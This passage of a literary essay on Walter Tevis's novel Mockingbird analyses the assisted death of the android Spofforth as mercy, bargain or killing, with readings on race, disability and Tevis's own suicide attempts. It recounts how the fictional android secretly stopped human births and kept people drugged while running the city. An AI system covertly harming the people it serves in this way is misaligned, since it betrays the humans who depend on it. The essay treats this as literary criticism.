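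Their reply turns out to be right about him. Once he tells Mary Lou what he wants and what he has done to get it, she offers to push him before he has finished painting the room.

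## His death, and whether he portrays a machine or a man

Mary Lou seems to get the idea of pushing Spofforth off the building from a film. When he describes his yearly climb to her in Tevis's novel, she pictures him on the roof as the ape in *King Kong* and herself as the girl, and something occurs to her. She keeps it to herself and asks how he stopped the births. He explains about the resistor, and she calls him a monster and a demon. She then makes him confirm that he could end the worldwide supply of sopors, and only after that tells him she could push him.

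She wants to wait until the baby is born and she knows how to look after it. Neither of them says aloud that he must stop the pills in return. Her chapter ends before he answers, and she calls the arrangement a pact only later, when talking to Bentley.

### How they keep the pact

Spofforth keeps his side of the bargain first. He helps at the birth and afterwards tells Mary Lou, who was too dazed to be sure, that he cut the cord. He brings her milk from a burger bar, nappies and laundry soap, and finds an antique feeding bottle in a shop. The birth is the only time she has ever really wanted a pill. A week later she gets him to stop distributing the pills.

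Spofforth is taking a risk. A few weeks earlier he wanted Mary Lou to have an abortion. Now he has helped to deliver the child and made other births possible, and all he has in return is her promise. If she changes her mind, he will be worse off than before.

It is less clear how much humanity gains. The dormitories sterilised nearly everyone of Mary Lou's age, and most older women must be past childbearing. Mary Lou says she can have more children and persuade other women to give up the pills, but there may be hardly any other women left who could conceive if they did. One possible exception was Annabel, a potter in the religious community where Bentley stayed. He told her she could have a baby if she stopped taking sopors, and she replied that she couldn't live there without them. She later burned herself to death in her workshop.

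Bentley finds Mary Lou at the zoo, asleep in the python's old cage, with Jane in a smaller one that used to hold iguanas. He wants to take them to California in a thought bus. Mary Lou agrees, but says she first has to help Spofforth die. She has promised him she will, and it frightens her. Bentley says he will help. He doesn't ask why Spofforth wants to die, or mention that Spofforth sent him to prison.

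### The third of June

The last chapter takes place on 3 June 2467, in the month when Spofforth usually makes his climb. He carries the baby, Jane, up the 102 storeys and waits in the dark, as near to the edge as his legs will take him. Bentley and Mary Lou need more than three hours for the stairs. When they arrive, Mary Lou takes Jane back and asks Spofforth to tell her when he is ready. He wants to wait for daylight so that he can see.

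The couple sit down, and Bentley lights a cigarette. A sparrow lands on Spofforth's forearm and stays there until the sun rises. Joy slowly comes over him, the same joy he felt when he first woke in Cleveland. He notices the hard surface under his feet, the wind and his heartbeat, and for a moment he loves his youth and strength for their own sake.

Spofforth doesn't look round when he says he is ready. Jane cries as Mary Lou puts her down by the door. He feels Mary Lou's hands on the small of his back, then a larger pair over them. As he begins to tip forward, he feels her mouth on his skin. He spreads his arms and falls towards Fifth Avenue, roaring and happy.

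The novel ends there, with California still only a plan. Bentley and Mary Lou have stopped narrating, so the reader never learns how they feel about what they have done. Spofforth chooses the hour and gives the word, and Mary Lou tells Bentley only that there will be some big changes. *Mockingbird (Tevis novel)*, an online encyclopedia article, wrongly says that at the end Bentley learns why Spofforth let humanity decline and the couple "force Spofforth to relinquish control".

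### Mercy, bargain or killing?

Two people push Spofforth off a roof, so his death is certainly a killing. Without the survival rule it would have been a suicide, because he would have jumped more than a century earlier. His makers meant to prevent his death, but they only ensured that somebody else would have to cause it. In some legal systems, the difference between suicide and killing decides whether helping someone die is a crime. In Switzerland, for example, people may help with a suicide if their motives are not selfish, but they may not kill someone who asks to die. The patient has to perform the final act, which Spofforth cannot do.

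His consent is about as strong as consent can be. He has wanted to die for well over a hundred years, he understands what will happen, and nobody has talked him into it. It is less clear that he has no alternative. Dutch law allows doctors to end a life on request, but only if the doctor and the patient are satisfied that there is no other reasonable solution. Mary Lou suggests that he could be a father to her children, and earlier she offered to write down his memories and teach him to read them. He turns down both offers. Probably no engineer now alive could do better. There were engineers when the Make Nines began to die, but they altered his brain to stop him from killing himself and did nothing about his unhappiness.

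His joy is a harder problem, because a friend who saw that he was suddenly glad to be alive might well want to stop. But he gives the word after the joy has come, so he still wants to die even while he feels it. The joy also seems to depend on his knowing that he will die within minutes, and we can't assume it would last if he were spared. Bentley and Mary Lou can't take it into account, because he is facing away from them.

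The pact is also a bargain that benefits the human race. But Mary Lou already has what she asked for, and she could leave for California that night without making the climb. She might fear that he would start the pills again if she broke her promise, but fear would not explain the kiss. She has loved him, been furious with him and pitied him, and by the end pity seems to be her main motive. Mercy is the best word for what she does, although she would probably not have offered it on the same terms if he had refused to stop the pills.

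Spofforth's death is not a punishment. Nobody on the roof mentions the missing children, and he never answers for them to anybody except Mary Lou. His death also leaves New York without the one person who could keep its machinery going, just as millions of people who have taken sopors since childhood are about to run out. Colin Greenland, a British novelist and critic, found the ending too easy, and he is right, because Tevis does not show what happens to a drugged population when the drugs stop. Still, keeping Spofforth alive against his will had already come close to ending humanity, so it would have been hard to justify making him live longer to deal with these problems.

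### A black man's body

Liz W. Faber, in *Robot Suicide* (2023), reads Spofforth's death as voluntary euthanasia and connects it with race, disability and eugenics. Euthanasia fits the scene well, because Spofforth asks to die, someone else has to act, and that person does so at least partly for his sake. The connections with race, disability and eugenics need testing against more of the book.

The reading of Spofforth in terms of race has the most support. The narrator describes him as a magnificent black man with curly hair, full lips and powerful hands, and never explains why the engineers wanted him to look like that. When Mary Lou asks, Spofforth says he has never known. Solange, the first of the series, was very white and had blue eyes.

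Spofforth's makers built a black man to work for them, left out his sexual organs, took his name from a telephone directory and set him to emptying ashtrays. When he wanted to die, a survival rule they had put in his mind prevented it. Terri Snyder's *The Power to Die* (2015), a history of slavery and suicide in British North America, describes a close parallel in the efforts of slave traders and owners to stop captives from killing themselves. Crews hung nets around slave ships to catch people who jumped.

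A racial reading also makes the ending less comfortable. Spofforth paints Mary Lou's walls, helps to deliver her child and then dies, leaving her free to start a new life with her family. American fiction has many black characters who help white ones and then disappear once they are no longer needed. Spofforth partly fits this pattern, whether or not Tevis intended it, but he differs in that he wants to die and the last chapter focuses on him.

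Eugenics explains more about the births in the novel than about Spofforth's death. He has been the head of population control, and he is himself a product of selective design. His body will never go bald or develop cataracts or arthritis, and the genetic engineers liked to call it an improvement on God's work. But nobody selects him for death, because his makers want to keep him.

Many disability activists worry that other people are too quick to agree when a disabled person says that life is not worth living. Bentley would worry them, because he agrees in three words. But Mary Lou thinks Spofforth is the most beautiful thing she has ever seen, and she first responds to his wish to die by suggesting reasons for living.

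### Tevis's own account

Tevis talked about Spofforth in a radio interview that KPFA's *The Probabilities Archive* dates to October 1981 and *Brick* magazine later printed. Richard Lupoff, one of the interviewers, praised the opening chapter as brilliant black humour. Tevis was pleased but said he had not thought of it that way. He told Wolinsky and colleagues that he had been "writing out of my own suicide attempt", and added that there had been a couple of them.

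The critic James Sallis has also written about the book's black humour, which is obvious when Spofforth arrives to kill himself and an apologetic door tells him the lift is out of order. The scene can be funny and still come from something terrible, and knowing its source makes Spofforth's scream on the roof much harder to laugh at.

Tevis also wanted a parallel with King Kong. He had seen the film when he was five or six and responded to the ape and "his feelings for us". In the novel, Spofforth shows Bentley a Kong film at their first meeting and has him read out a newspaper headline about a monster ape to prove he can read. They watch the rest in silence, until the ape falls from the skyscraper. The narrator blames the ape's ruin on his failure to express his love.

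Spofforth does better than Kong in this respect. He has told Mary Lou that he loves her, and she climbs the building of her own accord, whereas Kong carries off a screaming woman and aeroplanes shoot him down. Spofforth also carries a baby, but he hands her back to her mother. Critics have often read Kong as a white fantasy about black men, and Tevis may not have realised how much of that racial meaning he was taking on when he put a black android in the ape's place.

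Tevis borrowed the shape of the book from Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* (1850), which begins and ends with scenes on a scaffold in the middle of town. Hester Prynne stands there in front of a crowd, Tevis said, while "nobody's there to look at Spofforth". There is a further parallel that he did not mention. In Hawthorne's last scaffold scene, Hester's secret lover confesses in public and dies with her and their child beside him. Spofforth also dies on a high platform with a woman and her child nearby, but he has already confessed in private, while standing on a stepladder with a paintbrush in his hand.

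Spofforth covers the stain on Mary Lou's wall with an old painting, Bruegel's *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*. She likes its stillness but can't see why a leg is sticking out of the water, and she considers painting over it. Tevis told his interviewers that he loved W. H. Auden's poem about the picture even more than the picture. The poem is about how people carry on with their day while someone else suffers, as people in New York do on the morning Spofforth falls.

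The title is also connected with his death. It comes from a silent film's title card, which reads "Only the mockingbird sings at the edge of the woods." When Mary Lou repeats the sentence, the word "woods" completes a line of verse that Spofforth has been trying to remember for more than a century. The line opens Robert Frost's *Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening* (1923), in which a traveller is drawn to the dark woods but has promises to keep. Spofforth has been in that position nearly all his life. Kirkus complained of heavy symbolism, and it is difficult to disagree when one death scene includes Kong, Icarus, Frost and a sparrow.

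Tevis told Wolinsky and colleagues that for him *Mockingbird* was about "coming out of alcoholism", though he didn't insist that readers take it that way. He had been sober for nearly five years when Shirley Williams profiled him for *The Courier-Journal* in the month the book came out. He told her he was happier than he had ever been, and gave some of the credit to his psychotherapist. In *Walter Tevis in the New York Times*, the forum user pj quotes a 2020 article in which Tevis's son Will calls his father the hero of all his books, then corrects this to "antihero".

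Bentley is the character who recovers, not Spofforth, who is no happier after a century and a half and can't even get drunk. Bentley gives up sopors, learns to tolerate loneliness and anxiety, and returns to New York fit and unafraid, though he still drinks whisky, which is odd in a book about sobriety. Tevis seems to have divided himself between them, giving Spofforth the wish to die and Bentley the way out of it. On this reading, the ending is hopeful in the way Tevis said he intended, because the part of him that wanted to die is gone. The hope is uneasy, though, because Tevis got better and lived, while Spofforth gets the death that Tevis wanted when he was ill.

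### A depressed man among machines

If all this came from Tevis's own life, Spofforth may be just a depressed man in a robot's body. Tevis came close to saying so when he traced *The Man Who Fell to Earth* to a sense of "not really being human" and recognised something similar in *Mockingbird*. He also said that science fiction let him use psychological material that would have been a mess if he had written directly about himself.

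Spofforth calls himself both human and a machine in a single conversation. When Mary Lou calls him almost human, he wants sympathy and replies that he is human, except in birth and death. When she accuses him of wiping out humanity, he wants an excuse and tells her he is only equipment. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* discusses him in connection with robot existentialism, and his excuse is an example of what the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, pretending to have no choice. Spofforth's legs really do give him no choice at the edge of the roof, but nothing similar held him back from the amplifier.

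Jen Fawkes, writing in 2025, is interested in Spofforth as an uncanny figure. He unsettles Mary Lou, who lives with him, because he is so nearly a man. She sometimes gets up to find him sitting with his hands folded under his chin, or pacing the kitchen, and thinks of a ghost.

The best machine character in the novel is Bentley's thought bus, which starts talking to him one night on the road. It tells him that its makers programmed it with kind feelings, that it enjoys its work, and that it is never lonely because it is always in touch with the other buses. It says that only a Make Nine is alone in the way people are. Bentley thinks the bus is better programmed than humans are, and the bus agrees.

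The bus is hard to reconcile with the narrator's earlier statement that robots with synthetic brains have no emotions. What the bus says about itself proves little, since somebody built it to be pleasant. But in the last chapter the narrator describes the buses' small minds as contented and calls them the only splendour left in the city. Spofforth can sense them humming far below as he waits for the dawn, but it makes no difference to him.

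According to Spofforth, thought buses have existed since the twenty-second century, well before anyone built him. So people already knew how to make a machine that liked its job when they chose to copy an unhappy engineer instead. They may have had no option at first, because a bus has roughly the mind of a Make Four and could not run a city, but they did have one later, when the copies started killing themselves.

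Spofforth is a man in all but his body, but this objection is weaker than it seems, because an ordinary depressed man has no designer. Spofforth's makers decided what to copy, what to cut out and what to do when he wanted to die, and then put him in charge of the birth rate. Those decisions would be just as bad for any artificial mind that could want something strongly enough, whether or not it resembled Walter Tevis. We cannot learn from the novel whether such a mind is possible, because Tevis took Spofforth's feelings from his own life and never had to explain how a machine could have them.
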